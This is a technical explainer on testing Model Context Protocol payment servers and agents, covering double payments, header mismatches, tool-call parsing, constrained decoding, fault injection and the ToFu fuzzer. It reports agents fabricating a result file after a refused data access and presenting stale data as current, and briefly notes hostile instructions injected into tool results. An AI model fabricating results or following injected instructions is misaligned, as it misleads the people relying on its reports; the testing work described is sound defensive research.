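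Because the string passes through the client, an attacker may change it. Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) requires servers to protect it, for example with a cryptographic signature, if it affects authorisation, access to data or business logic. These rules suggest several tests:

- **One character of `requestState` changed.** The payment server must reject the request.
- **The amount changed from 50 to 400 after approval.** The server should reject the request. The specification recommends that the protected string include a digest of the original call's important arguments.
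- **The string sent by another customer or after its expiry.** The server should reject it in both cases.
- **The same valid retry sent twice.** The server should record only one payment. The checks in the previous tests do not guarantee this, and the specification leaves it to any server that needs single use to enforce it.
- **The answer left out.** The server should ask again, not return an error. A test that expects an error would wrongly fail a correct server.

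In an example from the release candidate's announcement, a server asks the user whether to delete three files and returns an unprotected `requestState`. The string looks encrypted but is only Base64, and it decodes to `{"step":1,"files":["a","b","c"]}`. If a server trusted such a string, a client could replace the file names after the user had agreed to the deletion. The final specification's example uses a placeholder for a protected string.

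### A lost reply and a second payment

A client also retries when it has lost a reply. Suppose the server follows the three steps from the previous section and marks a payment as sent only after telling the bank to pay. One broken connection can then cause two payments:

1. The client sends `confirm_payment` for `pay_7Q2M` as request 8.
2. The server sees that the payment has not gone through and tells the bank to pay. The bank sends 50 euros.
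3. The response stream breaks. The server treats this as a cancellation and stops before marking the payment as sent.
4. The client sends the same call again as request 9.
5. The server still sees an unsent payment, so the bank sends another 50 euros.

The protocol's rules permit each of these steps. Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) rules out resuming the stream and requires the server to treat a disconnect as a cancellation, after which it should stop work as soon as practical. Model Context Protocol's *Cancellation* (2026) lets servers ignore a cancellation notice if the work is complete or cannot be cancelled, but a poorly written server might stop at an arbitrary point in the work.

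According to an unofficial copy of the Model Context Protocol changelog, clients "MUST re-issue" a lost request under a new ID. This probably means that a client that wants the result has to send a new request, because it can't resume the old one. Taken literally, the rule would force a client to repeat a payment even if the customer had changed her mind.

A request ID only matches a reply to its request, so the new ID does not cause the double payment. Under the new revision, a client may reuse an ID after receiving the reply. The server therefore needs some other way to recognise the second call as a repeat.

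A single-use handle provides one. As in the fix for overlapping calls, the server marks `pay_7Q2M` as used before it contacts the bank, and it refuses later confirmations. This prevents a second payment, but if the server stops after marking the handle and before contacting the bank, the server will refuse the retry and the supplier will receive nothing.

An idempotency key, a value that identifies one intended action and stays the same across retries, avoids both problems. The receiver performs the action once and answers any repeat with the stored result. Here the server can send `pay_7Q2M` to the bank as the key. If the payment is marked as started but not finished when a retry arrives, the server repeats its request with the same key, and the bank pays only if it has not already done so.

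The table shows how many euros the supplier receives after one interrupted attempt and one retry:

| Where the first attempt stops | Mark after paying | Single-use handle only | Handle plus bank key |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the server's check, before the bank pays | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| After the bank pays, before the server marks the payment as sent | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| After the server marks the payment as sent | 50 | 50 | 50 |

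A tester can reproduce all three rows by breaking the connection at each point in a test copy of the server, retrying under a new ID and reading the bank's test account. The test should check that the supplier was paid exactly 50 euros, because a check only for double payment would also pass a server that never paid. The last column holds only if the bank still stores the key, so a late retry needs a separate test.

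`create_payment` needs a different solution, because the client has no handle until the reply arrives. If the reply is lost, a retry records a second payment with a second handle. The money is sent twice only if the agent confirms both payments. To prevent the duplicate, the tool could accept an idempotency key as an argument. The agent framework should supply this key and reuse it for retries, since the model may generate a new one if it writes the call again.

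MCP does not require any of this. According to TinyFish's *the protocol learned to stop and ask*, the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, noted in May 2026 guidance that idempotency "is not directly enforced by MCP".

### Polling a long payment

If the bank takes 40 seconds to pay, the connection has more time to break. With the tasks extension, the server can answer immediately with a task ID and continue working, while the client checks progress with `tasks/get`. If a status check is lost, the client can safely repeat it because checking the status does not start another payment.

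The first reply can still get lost, and then the client has no task ID to check. It also cannot ask for a list of its tasks, because the new revision removed `tasks/list`. Without sessions, a server could not safely limit the list to the right client. The client therefore has to call `confirm_payment` again, and the server still needs an idempotency key or a similar safeguard.

Model Context Protocol's *Tasks* contains several rules that a general suite can test. A server must store a task before returning its ID, so an immediate `tasks/get` must find it. The server must never return a task to a client that has not declared support for the extension. If a client answers the same question twice, the server should ignore the second answer. The protocol's C# SDK also tracks questions on the client side so that the client handles each one at most once.

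A task that ends in a declined payment has the status `completed`, because the tool returned a result, even if that result has `isError` set to true. The status `failed` is only for JSON-RPC errors. A client that treats `completed` as success will report a declined payment to the customer as successful.

Cancellation is also easy to test wrongly, because the server must acknowledge a valid `tasks/cancel` request but does not have to stop the work, and the task may still finish as `completed`. The tester should check that the final status agrees with the bank's records rather than always expect `cancelled`.

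Tasks also make it easier to overload a server. The trade publication Forkast warns of "hit-and-run" attacks, in which a caller starts work and disconnects. A tester can start many slow tasks, disconnect, and check whether other customers can still pay.

### Headers that contradict the message

Under the new revision, an HTTP request repeats the method and the tool's name in its headers, so that a gateway can route or block a call without reading the body. A tester can make the headers and body disagree, for example by putting `create_payment` in the `Mcp-Name` header while the body calls `confirm_payment`. A gateway that allows this agent to create payments but not confirm them would let the request through. A server that reads the body must reject the request with HTTP status 400 and error -32020, and must do the same if one of these headers is missing.

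The tester should then repeat the request with `2025-11-25` in the `MCP-Protocol-Version` header. That revision does not require these headers to match the body, so a server that supports both revisions might follow the body and confirm the payment. The specification therefore recommends that gateways relying on the headers reject requests that declare an older version or no version.

A server that receives a version it does not support, such as `1900-01-01`, should return error -32022 and a list of supported versions. Testers need to use the final codes. Earlier drafts used -32001 for mismatched headers and -32004 for unsupported versions, so a test based on a draft would fail a correct server.

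### Old clients and new servers

Old and new programs will have to coexist for some time. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) describes the expected outcome for each combination. These are the main ones:

| Client supports | Server supports | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Old revisions only | New revision only | The connection fails; the server should name the versions it supports |
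| New revision only | Old revisions only | The connection fails; the server may return an error, stay silent or even carry out the call |
| Both | Old revisions only | The client falls back to `initialize`, and calls work |
| Old revisions only | Both | The server accepts `initialize`, and calls work |

The second row is the most dangerous for payments. Both revisions use `tools/call`, so an old server that ignores the parts of a request it doesn't recognize might still carry out a new client's call. If the client then rejected the reply as invalid, the customer could see an error for a payment that had gone through. The tester has to check the payment records as well as the error.

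Clients that support both revisions need a reliable way to tell old servers from new ones. Over HTTP, the client has to read the error in the body before deciding to fall back to `initialize`, because new servers also return status 400 for unsupported versions and mismatched headers. On standard input and output, the client can send `server/discover` first. According to the Model Context Protocol's TypeScript SDK documentation, an old server that never answers this request delays the connection until the client's time limit expires.

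If a new client omits or misspells the version field in `_meta`, a server that supports both revisions may process the request under the old rules without reporting a problem. The database company pgEdge describes this fault and guards against it in its own MCP server by also checking the version in the HTTP header. A useful test sends a correct header with a misspelt field and confirms that the server reports an error.

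### How far migration has gone

SDKs quickly added support for the 2026-07-28 revision, although the Rust SDK's support was still in beta at the July release. Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28* explains that version 2 of the TypeScript SDK uses the older protocol until a developer explicitly selects the new one. An application can therefore have the latest SDK and still open sessions. Oracle's Java team, in Inside Java (2026), recommends migrating in a way that keeps existing users' connections working.

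Most server developers may have little application code to change. Alexander describes an automated survey in which a language model classified how servers in 1,000 randomly chosen open-source repositories used session IDs. The application code did not use them in 90.0% of the repositories, and it stored application data by session in 2.5%. Another 0.7% were gateways that used the ID for routing and needed a new design.

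The survey probably understates how many servers depend on hidden state, because it looked only for session IDs. Alexander notes that the most common stateful servers run locally and keep data in process memory, without a session ID. These servers still work when each client starts its own process. But if the payment server kept "the current payment" in a single variable, it could pass every test on one customer's computer and then confirm the wrong customer's payment when several customers shared it over HTTP.

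## Testing how the agent handles broken calls and broken results

Even if a payment server handles every bad message correctly, the customer can still get a wrong answer. The agent framework may lose a call that the model generated correctly, or the model may receive "Declined: insufficient funds" and report that the payment went through. To find these faults, testers have to check what happens to both the model's output and the results returned to it.

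### From the model's text to a tool call

Developers usually train a model to put special markers before and after each tool call in its text. The framework, or the serving engine that runs the model, looks for the markers, reads the tool's name and parses the arguments. Formats differ between models, so a parser written for one may fail on another.

The author of vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* ran into several such faults with Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. On a benchmark of 4,000 requests, Moonshot's own service produced 1,286 tool calls with no schema errors. The same benchmark on vLLM, an open-source serving engine, produced only 218 usable calls. There were three causes:

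- vLLM left out the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so the model often continued in plain prose.
- It converted empty messages in the conversation history into lists, and the text of those lists ended up in the prompt.
- Its parser expected call identifiers such as `functions.search:2` and took the tool's name from the part after the dot. When the model wrote `search:2`, the parser raised an error and discarded the whole call.

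After fixes, 1,007 of 1,325 attempted calls were valid. Some of the other 318 named tools that the request had not offered.

A low score on a tool-calling benchmark may be caused by the engine rather than the model. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) compared several engines on tasks that should leave a simulated system in a known state. With Llama-3.1-8B, agreement with the expected state was 0.34 to 0.41 on three common engines, which failed to parse the model's calls or rejected its conversation history. Agreement was 0.81 to 0.85 on the researchers' own engine.

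Testers can check a parser without running a model by feeding it stored outputs. Useful test cases include a call with prose before it, two calls in one message, a call that stops halfway, and a recipient name that contains the closing marker. For each, the parser should produce exactly the intended calls or report an error. The worst outcome is a call that the parser drops without an error, because the model may continue as if the call had run. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote tool calls as ordinary message text in an average of 1.8 turns per trial, and those calls never ran.

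### Reject, repair, retry or guess

Suppose the model writes the amount as the string `"50"`. The framework can reject the call and stop, return the error to the model and let it retry, or repair the call by converting the string to a number. If the model makes a worse mistake, such as calling a nonexistent tool named `pay`, the framework can substitute a likely match, such as `create_payment`.

Most frameworks support retries in some form. According to Woo and colleagues, a plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) retries a failed tool up to three times with advice to the model, and the OpenAI Agents SDK turns a tool's exception into a message the model can read. The researchers surveyed the documentation in October 2026 and found no controlled evaluation of these mechanisms. The Agentic AI Foundation demonstrates a retry with a tool called `transfer_funds`. The server checks the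 arguments against the schema before it accesses the ledger, and the agent corrects its call if the check fails.

Repairing invalid calls can save many of them if the intended meaning is clear. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (2026) changed the form of tools, for example by merging them into one, and compared rejecting invalid calls with executing the original calls they corresponded to. With all tools merged, Qwen3-30B-A3B succeeded 69 percentage points more often when its invalid calls were executed. These calls typically used a tool's old name. But on another variant, Qwen2.5-14B did 13 points better when invalid calls were rejected and it could retry.

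The experiment had a fixed table linking each invalid call to a real one, but a payment framework usually has no such table. If the model writes `"1,500"`, the customer may mean 1,500 euros or, if the comma is a decimal separator, 1.50 euros. Only 1.50 is within the schema's limit of 500, so a framework that tries readings until one validates will pay 1.50 euros. A tester should compare the repaired call with the original text and fail any repair that required choosing between two amounts or recipients.

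### How often models write invalid calls

Schema error rates vary widely between models. *Beyond Itinerary Planning* (2025), a benchmark of travel tasks, counts schema errors, such as giving a place name where the tool required coordinates, only among calls that parsed. Ministral 3 models made errors in 3.0% to 7.4% of these calls and Llama models in 33.3% to 49.2%.

Stronger models also make mistakes when a task is long or the tools are unfamiliar. In *AgentEscapeBench* (2026), GPT-5 omitted a required parameter an average of 8.7 times per task at one difficulty level, and MiniMax-M2 did so 13.4 times at a higher level. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) sent ten models 600 probes through each of two interfaces. The models invented a tool name 34 times when they wrote raw JSON and three times when the interface enforced a schema.

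Error rates are much lower on simpler tasks. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema for the answer. GPT-5.4's answers parsed and fitted the schema 99.3% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's did so 97.9% of the time. The task was data extraction, which involves no choice of tool, so error rates for tool calls may be higher. Even a small error rate adds up over a long task. If 2% of calls are invalid and the errors are independent, an agent that makes 20 calls has a 33% chance of making at least one invalid call.

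### Constrained decoding

Serving software can also prevent schema errors while the model is writing. A model produces text in tokens, short pieces such as a word, a digit or a bracket. Constrained decoding blocks every token that could not lead to valid text:

1. Before the model starts, the software compiles the tool's schema into a grammar that records what may come next at each point.
2. The model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary.
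3. The software masks each token that has no schema-valid continuation, which sets its probability to zero.
4. It rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.
5. It updates its position in the grammar and returns to step 2 until the call is complete.

Suppose the model has written `"amount":` and gives a quotation mark a probability of 0.70, the digit 5 a probability of 0.24 and the digit 4 a probability of 0.06. The schema requires a number, so the software masks the quotation mark to prevent the model from writing the amount as a string. The two digits together have a probability of 0.30, so 5 now gets 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80 and 4 gets 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.20.

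*Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) tested constrained decoding on five small models. Without constraints, between 78.6% and 92.9% of their outputs fitted the schema. With either XGrammar or Outlines, two popular libraries, every output did. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to compile a schema, while Outlines averaged 2.0 to 4.9 seconds, depending on the model.

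The guarantee covers only the rules in the grammar. *ExtractBench* (2026) notes that each provider it tested supports only a subset of JSON Schema, so a rule such as `maximum` may have no effect. Structured mode also lowered the share of valid outputs on complex schemas, perhaps because a model that is having trouble can no longer skip a field.

The model also has to finish the call before it reaches its output length limit. If the output is cut off partway through the recipient, it is only the beginning of a valid call. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) found that a 256-token limit cut off 59.2% of Qwen3-8B's answers to mathematics questions. When the model reasoned before answering, it used all 256 tokens on the reasoning and never reached an answer.

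A mask can even hide a mistake. Suppose the model is about to write 5000, but the grammar enforces the limit of 500. After `500`, the software masks another zero, so the model closes the bracket and the server receives a valid call for 500 euros. Without the mask, the server would have rejected 5000 and the model could have asked the customer.

Valid calls with wrong contents are common enough to matter. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026) lists three kinds that its constraints did not prevent: a wrong value, a wrong choice among the allowed options, and a missing optional argument that the model should have inferred. In Singh and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 gave exactly the right value for 79.8% of fields and got every field right in 46.9% of its answers. Exact matching is strict, since it counts "United States" as wrong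 where the reference says "American", but this does not explain all of the errors.

Constraining a model's output can also change whether it calls a tool at all. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) restricted the output to valid tool names and a few special options such as "None". On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in choosing a tool rose from 49.5% to 78.1%. On another, which included requests that no tool could serve, Qwen2.5-3B's reliability score fell from 83.6% to 60.9%. The tests for a payment agent should therefore include requests for which the right response is not to pay.

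### Faults to inject into results

The other half of the exchange starts when the server replies. In fault injection, a tester deliberately introduces an error to see how the rest of the system copes. A small program between the server and the client can let the real call run and alter the result on its way back. For the payment tools, the tester might inject these faults:

| Fault | What comes back | Sound response |
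|---|---|---|
| Truncated JSON | `{"payment_id": "pay_7Q` | The framework reports an unreadable result; nobody confirms `pay_7Q` |
| Missing field | `{"status": "created"}` | The model does not invent a `payment_id` |
| Wrong type | `{"payment_id": 72}` | The agent stops and reports the problem |
| Stale data | "Awaiting confirmation", stored before the payment went out | The model notices the old timestamp |
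| Timeout | Nothing within 30 seconds | The agent says that the outcome is unknown |
| Late reply | The first answer, after the framework has already retried | The framework matches it by `id` and does not apply it to the retry |
| Duplicated reply | The same answer twice | The agent reports one payment |
| Contradiction | The text says "declined", the structured field says "sent" | The agent reports the conflict |
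| False success | `isError` is false although the bank declined | The agent checks the payment's status |

Damaged JSON and duplicated replies mainly test the framework, while stale or contradictory data test the model. The test in the last row needs extra preparation because the payment server has no tool for looking up a payment. The agent therefore could not discover the false success, and missing it would not be evidence about the agent's quality. The tester has to add such a tool or leave some other clue.

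### AgentCheck

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) automates this kind of test for MCP servers. It first runs the agent normally and records every result, then reruns the task with the recorded results, changing one of them. If the agent departs from its original path and makes a new call, that call goes to the live server. The developer can then add a possible fix and repeat the run with the same fault.

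The library contains 12 types of fault with ten scenarios each. Four types concern execution: timeouts, server errors, refused permission and renamed fields. Four concern data: stale values, contradictions, answers to a different question and empty results. The other four contain hostile instructions or false claims. Fixed rules decide whether the agent passes, for example by checking that it did not invent a value after a timeout. A language model also labels whether the agent noticed the fault and whether it recovered, but these labels do not affect the score.

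| Agent | Execution (of 40) | Data (of 40) | Security (of 40) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 39 | 29 | 37 | 105 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, direct tool calls | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reason-and-act loop | 40 | 19 | 37 | 96 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 39 | 15 | 35 | 89 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26 | 13 | 38 | 77 |

Every agent did worst on faulty data. In one scenario, the user asked for India's current population and the altered result gave the 2011 census figure, labelled with its year. Three of the five agents presented it as current.

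A fix that retries failed calls raised Llama's score on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. It did not help with stale data, where the score went from 4 to 3, because a retry helps only if the software detects the failure. For `confirm_payment`, a retry would also need the protection against double payment described in the previous section.

The scores are more informative about kinds of fault than about today's best agents. Apart from DeepSeek's, the models were at least a year old when the study appeared. Mazumder and Lia also wrote the data scenarios themselves, injected only one fault per run, and asked readers to treat the findings as a hypothesis.

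### Noticing a fault and recovering from it

An agent can notice a fault without recovering from it, for example by reporting a timeout but leaving the invoice unpaid. It may also ignore a wrong balance and still pay the right supplier. Kraishan measured noticing and recovery separately in 1,920 trials, using three pairs of Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen models. In each pair, one model reasoned at length before acting and the other did not. The 24 tasks came from a function-calling benchmark with simulated services such as travel booking and share trading.

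Each faulty trial contained one fault, and later calls worked normally. A language model judged from the agent's next message whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. A trial counted as recovered if it reached the same end state as a fault-free run with the same agent model.

| Fault | Treated as a problem | Same end state |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
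| Tool removed | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Parameter renamed | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed nearly all explicit errors but missed about two in five wrong values. Yet only removing a tool clearly reduced recovery. The wrong values left the end state largely intact because Kraishan changed only what the agent read and left the service's stored data alone. An agent could therefore tell a customer a false balance without lowering measured recovery, because every account would still be correct.

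The reasoning models noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their partners but changed their next action 10.4 points more often, with no clear difference in recovery. Three pairs are too few to generalise from, and most of the effect came from Qwen. A system-prompt instruction to check every result, tested only on the Claude pair, made no measurable difference.

Telling the agent what it can do next may help more. In *Outcome Monitors*, Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026) use a monitor to check tool results against rules such as "a price is not negative". When a result breaks a rule, the monitor passes it to the agent with a note that names the problem and lists tools the agent can use to recover. This raised task completion from 10.9% to 28.1% on ToolMaze, a benchmark with failing tools. In a separate control, removing the list of tools eliminated the gain.

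The right recovery also depends on the fault. In Woo and colleagues' classification, an agent should repeat the call after a temporary error, send a corrected call after an error in the arguments, and stop after a refusal. On their own, five of six models repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37% of cases. The researchers then added a note stating the kind of error and the appropriate response.

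The note's placement strongly affected some models. Without a note, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after a refusal in 95% of cases. This fell to 2% when the note replaced the failed call in the conversation, and rose to 100% when the failed call stayed and the note followed as a new user message. In a small trial, a coding agent used a data service that refused access. When the failed call stayed and the note followed it, the agent reported the problem in all 12 runs. Without the note, it fabricated a result file in a third of runs with one model and half with the other.

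### Valid results that frameworks change

An agent can respond only to the error signals that its framework passes on. Patodiya tested how four frameworks (Google ADK, LangChain, Microsoft Agent Framework and OpenAI Agents) pass on tool results, using 18 prepared results, or fixtures. Every fixture was a valid MCP message. The test ran without a model. It recorded what each framework gave to the application's code and what it prepared for a model, and compared both with the original result.

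Each comparison used an explicit contract listing what the receiving program needs. For an error, the contract required a clear success or failure signal. Patodiya counted a divergence when one framework met a contract and another did not at the same stage. Frameworks diverged on 13 pairs of fixture and task. Four involved structured values, two involved the error flag, and seven involved images, audio, linked documents and similar content.

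OpenAI Agents kept the error flag for the application's code but left it out of the ordinary message to the model. If a payment server sets the flag and returns "Declined: insufficient funds", the model can still tell from the text that the payment failed. If the text is only "Reference 8841", it can't.

Another fixture had `deny` in the structured field and `allow` in the text. By default, a program reading the message OpenAI Agents sent to the model obtained `allow`, but an optional setting changed this to `deny`. A similar setting in LangChain passed on both values, so the program could at least detect the conflict.

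A program can parse the text as JSON when the structured field is missing. Across 96 recorded positions, this raised the number of exact matches from 49 to 74, but it also produced five wrong values and nine values for fields that the original result did not contain.

The contracts are stricter than MCP. Under the protocol, a result without an `isError` flag counts as a success, while Patodiya's contract requires an explicit signal. MCP also does not specify how an application should present a decoded result to its model, and a program that displays only text may have no use for an image's description. Some differences depend on a single choice in the contract. When Patodiya treated a missing optional field as equivalent to `null`, 18 of OpenAI Agents' 21 failures on rich content disappeared. The total stayed at 13 because other frameworks still differed.

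The 13 divergences do not give a failure rate either. Patodiya chose the fixtures to exercise features that frameworks might lose, but a real payment server might return only short text. The only primary fixture without a divergence was plain text. The study also covers just one version of each framework, and several divergences may share a cause.

The first version of its checker was also faulty and missed one of 12 errors planted in a trial, a swap of text between two documents. Patodiya repaired the checker, tested it on 12 new errors and reanalysed the recordings, which raised the count from 11 to 13. A simpler check that accepted any schema-valid output caught none of 36 planted changes in meaning.

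### Repeated trials and a worked interval

Patodiya ran each fixture three times and got the same outcome every time, as expected of ordinary software. A model usually samples its tokens partly at random, so the same agent can pass a test on one run and fail it on the next. In Kraishan's study, two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. The timeout's 59.6% agreement is close to this ordinary variation, although it would look like serious damage if compared with only a single clean run.

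Temperature controls this randomness, and setting it to zero reduces the variation but may not remove it. When Verma changed only the software component that computes the model's attention, the text changed on 39% to 55% of prompts. AgentCheck ran at temperature zero and reproduced its outcomes exactly on 36 repeated scenarios. But Llama passed five of ten permission tests in the main comparison and three of ten in the baseline for testing fixes.

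A success rate therefore needs an interval. Suppose a tester gives the payment agent a timeout in ten independent trials, and it responds correctly in eight. The observed rate is p = 0.8, with n = 10. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, uses z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.717

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) / (1 + z²/n) = 0.227

The interval runs from 49% to 94%, so the agent might handle this fault anywhere from about half the time to nearly always. With 80 successes in 100 trials, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%.

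The same calculation applies to AgentCheck's groups of ten. Llama's score of 3 out of 10 on timeouts gives an interval of 11% to 60%, and its score of 10 out of 10 with retries gives 72% to 100%. These intervals do not overlap, so the improvement is probably real. On stale data, Llama's score fell from 4 to 3, but the intervals are 17% to 69% and 11% to 60%, so the decline may be due to chance.

Repeating the same scenarios does not always add information. Suppose a tester runs ten payment scenarios ten times each, and the agent passes eight of them every time and fails the other two every time. That makes 80 successes in 100 runs, but the evidence about other scenarios still comes from only ten cases, so the confidence interval should be wider than 100 independent runs would give. Kraishan allowed for this by resampling whole tasks instead of single trials. For the plausible wrong values,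 this gave an interval of 45.7% to 71.2%, about two and a half times as wide as if all 374 trials had been independent.

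## Schema-valid arguments that break a tool's promises

A call can fit the schema, arrive at the right time and still make a tool do something that its description rules out. Suppose the payment server gains a third tool:

```json
{
  "name": "save_receipt",
  "description": "Save a receipt in the customer's receipts folder.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payment_id": { "type": "string" },
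      "file_name": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["payment_id", "file_name"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The schema requires only that `file_name` be a string, so it accepts a path that leads out of the folder. If the tool's code joins the folder and the name without checking where the result lies, it may overwrite another program's settings with a receipt and then report success. This fault, called path traversal, causes no crash and the reply has the right form, so oracles that check only for crashes and malformed replies miss it.

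JSON Schema has a single type for text, so a path, a web address, a database query and a shell command are all strings, even though each needs its own check. The developer could add a `pattern` that allows only letters, digits and a file extension, which would block the path. But a pattern checks only the text, so if the receipts folder contains a symbolic link, an entry that points elsewhere on the disk, a harmless-looking name can still lead outside the folder.

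### How ToFu turns descriptions into tests

The description often shows what a string is for. *ToFu* (Ananto, Prevost-Avenel and colleagues, 2026) uses it to choose security tests for MCP tools. The paper assumes an attacker may control any argument by influencing what the model reads, so each tool has to check its own inputs. Its fuzzer calls the tools without a model in between.

ToFu has 74 checks, which Ananto and colleagues call sanitizers. Most correspond to a class in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses. Each check has four parts: the kind of argument it applies to, a set of bad values, the rule that the tool must keep, and the evidence needed to judge whether the tool kept it. A check for `file_name` would apply to path-like arguments, supply paths that lead out of a folder, require that files stay inside that folder, and use a record of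 the files opened as evidence.

A test runs as follows:

1. ToFu reads the tool's name, description and schema.
2. A language model, GPT-4.1, selects the checks that suit the tool. For checks on input values, it also writes a rule for how the tool should respond to a bad one.
3. In a second request, the model adapts known bad values to the schema, which gives about 11 starting inputs per tool.
4. Atheris, Google's coverage-guided fuzzer for Python, mutates the inputs for 60 seconds. ToFu converts the results into arguments that fit the schema, so that they get past validation.
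5. After each call, the checks examine what happened, and ToFu records any violation with the call that caused it.

For Python servers, ToFu uses 21 tracers, hooks on functions that open files, start programs or contact the network. If `save_receipt` opens a file, a tracer records the path. The check then resolves any symbolic links and tests whether the file is inside the permitted folder. The tester sets that folder's location in the configuration, since the description doesn't give it.

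The tracers don't work on JavaScript servers, so there ToFu relies mainly on the reply. Let V(x) mean that a check considers the input x bad, and let T(x) be the tool's response:

violation = V(x) ∧ ¬Reject(T(x))

The symbols mean "and" and "not", so a violation is a bad input that the tool did not reject. This evidence is weaker because ToFu could report a bug that isn't there. For example, if `save_receipt` kept only the last part of the path and saved the file safely, it would still return success.

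### What the language model decides

Ananto and colleagues stress that ordinary code, not the language model, judges whether a tool is vulnerable. The code checks whether a file lies outside a folder or an address belongs to a private network, and no model runs during the fuzzing.

That is accurate for the tracers, but the model has more influence over the checks on replies. Its rule for each check requires the tool to reject the bad value, allows it to return one of a few listed fallbacks such as an empty list, or allows it to accept the value. This choice determines whether ToFu treats the same successful reply as a violation. For 182 of the 508 candidate bugs in the main evaluation, the evidence is that a tool accepted a bad value. For the other 326, ToFu observed the dangerous operation itself or found the unescaped value in the output.

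The model also affects which checks run. Eleven run on every call, 35 run whenever their evidence appears, 27 run only if the model selects them, and one is never used. When Ananto and colleagues enabled every check on every tool, the number of reports more than doubled. On tools flagged only in this setup, over 90% of the reports were false.

Because the model selects which checks to run, the normal version also missed 13 real bugs that the version with every check enabled found. Five were in a WordPress server written in JavaScript, for which the model had selected a network tracer that exists only for Python instead of a check on the address itself.

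With both of the model's tasks removed, ToFu kept 293 candidates, about two thirds of the original number. But 289 of them belonged to two classes whose checks run regardless of the description, and no path traversal candidates remained.

### A screenshot tool that reads local files

One of the servers offers a tool that takes a screenshot of a web page. Its schema describes the `url` argument as "The URL of the webpage to screenshot", and the code checks only that the value is a valid URL. URLs can also refer to files on the local disk.

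The model selected eight checks for this argument, including one that allows only HTTP and HTTPS addresses, and specified that the tool must reject anything they flagged. When ToFu sent the address of a local file, the tool returned an image of the file's contents. Because the server runs on JavaScript, ToFu found the fault from the successful reply alone.

Ananto and colleagues repeated the call by hand and confirmed that the tool would show any file that the server's user could read. When given a folder's address, it returned a picture of the folder's contents. The type check passed and every call returned normally, and only the word "webpage" indicated that local files were out of bounds.

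### Counting the bugs

Ananto and colleagues started with 13,875 records of MCP servers and narrowed them to Python and JavaScript projects with at least ten stars on GitHub. Of the 1,404 that offered tools, they could install and query 482, and 273 of those had at least one tool that returned a successful result. Those 273 servers contain 3,405 tools.

ToFu flagged 508 candidate bugs in 147 servers. The researchers then reproduced the candidates and read the code to understand what each server was for. They rejected 103 as not vulnerable, about one in five, and removed 152 duplicates. The remaining 253 bugs affect 343 tools in 118 servers:

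| Class | What the tool does | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Reflected output | Returns markup from an argument without escaping it | 115 |
| Path traversal | Reads or writes a file outside the permitted folder | 64 |
| Log injection | Copies line breaks into a log, so one entry can look like several | 58 |
| Server-side request forgery | Sends a request to an address the caller should not reach | 7 |
| Data exfiltration | Reads a sensitive file and sends it elsewhere | 5 |
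| Command injection | Runs part of an argument as a system command | 3 |
| Leftover file | Leaves a temporary file behind | 1 |

One bug can affect several tools, so there are more affected tools than bugs. The 343 affected tools are 10% of all 3,405 tools, but many of those 3,405 never ran. ToFu executed about 1,500 tools in each of three later runs on the same servers, and 343 would be about 23% of that number.

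The 253 bugs include both serious and minor faults. Reflected output and log injection account for 173 of them (68%). Reflected output is dangerous if an application displays the text as part of a web page, but a program that treats it as plain text is unaffected. Ananto and colleagues consider log injection low impact if the text reaches only a debug log.

The servers are also not a random sample, so the finding that 43% had a bug applies to popular open-source servers that run without much preparation. Most of the servers dropped at the last stage needed a login or an outside service, or crashed on startup. A real payment server would probably have been dropped too, because its tools need a bank.

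Ananto and colleagues report no responses from the servers' maintainers, so the count of 253 bugs depends on the researchers' own review. Reproducing a call shows that the behaviour is real, but a maintainer might still say it is intended.

The list of bugs also varies between runs. Three runs with identical settings gave 436, 428 and 427 candidates, but only 342 appeared in all three. A developer should therefore check a fix by replaying the recorded call, since a new run may miss the bug even if it's still there. Longer runs find a few more bugs. Ananto and colleagues ran the fuzzer for 24 hours on each of 34 servers, and 22 of the 253 bugs appeared only in these runs.

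ToFu tests one call at a time, so it could find a bad path in `save_receipt` but not a fault that requires creating a payment first. Testing can also damage the tester's machine. During the evaluation, one server deleted files outside its workspace, and another closed terminal sessions it had not opened.

### Is a description a security specification?

Developers write descriptions to help a model pick the right tool, usually in a sentence or two, and many don't have attackers in mind. The screenshot tool's author might have written "webpage" but also want to capture pages stored on her own disk, in which case ToFu has enforced a promise she didn't mean to make.

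The method also favours vague descriptions. If the developer of `save_receipt` deleted the words "in the customer's receipts folder", the code would be just as dangerous, but the method would find no broken promise. A tool whose description says it can read any file on the machine also breaks no promise when it reads a password file.

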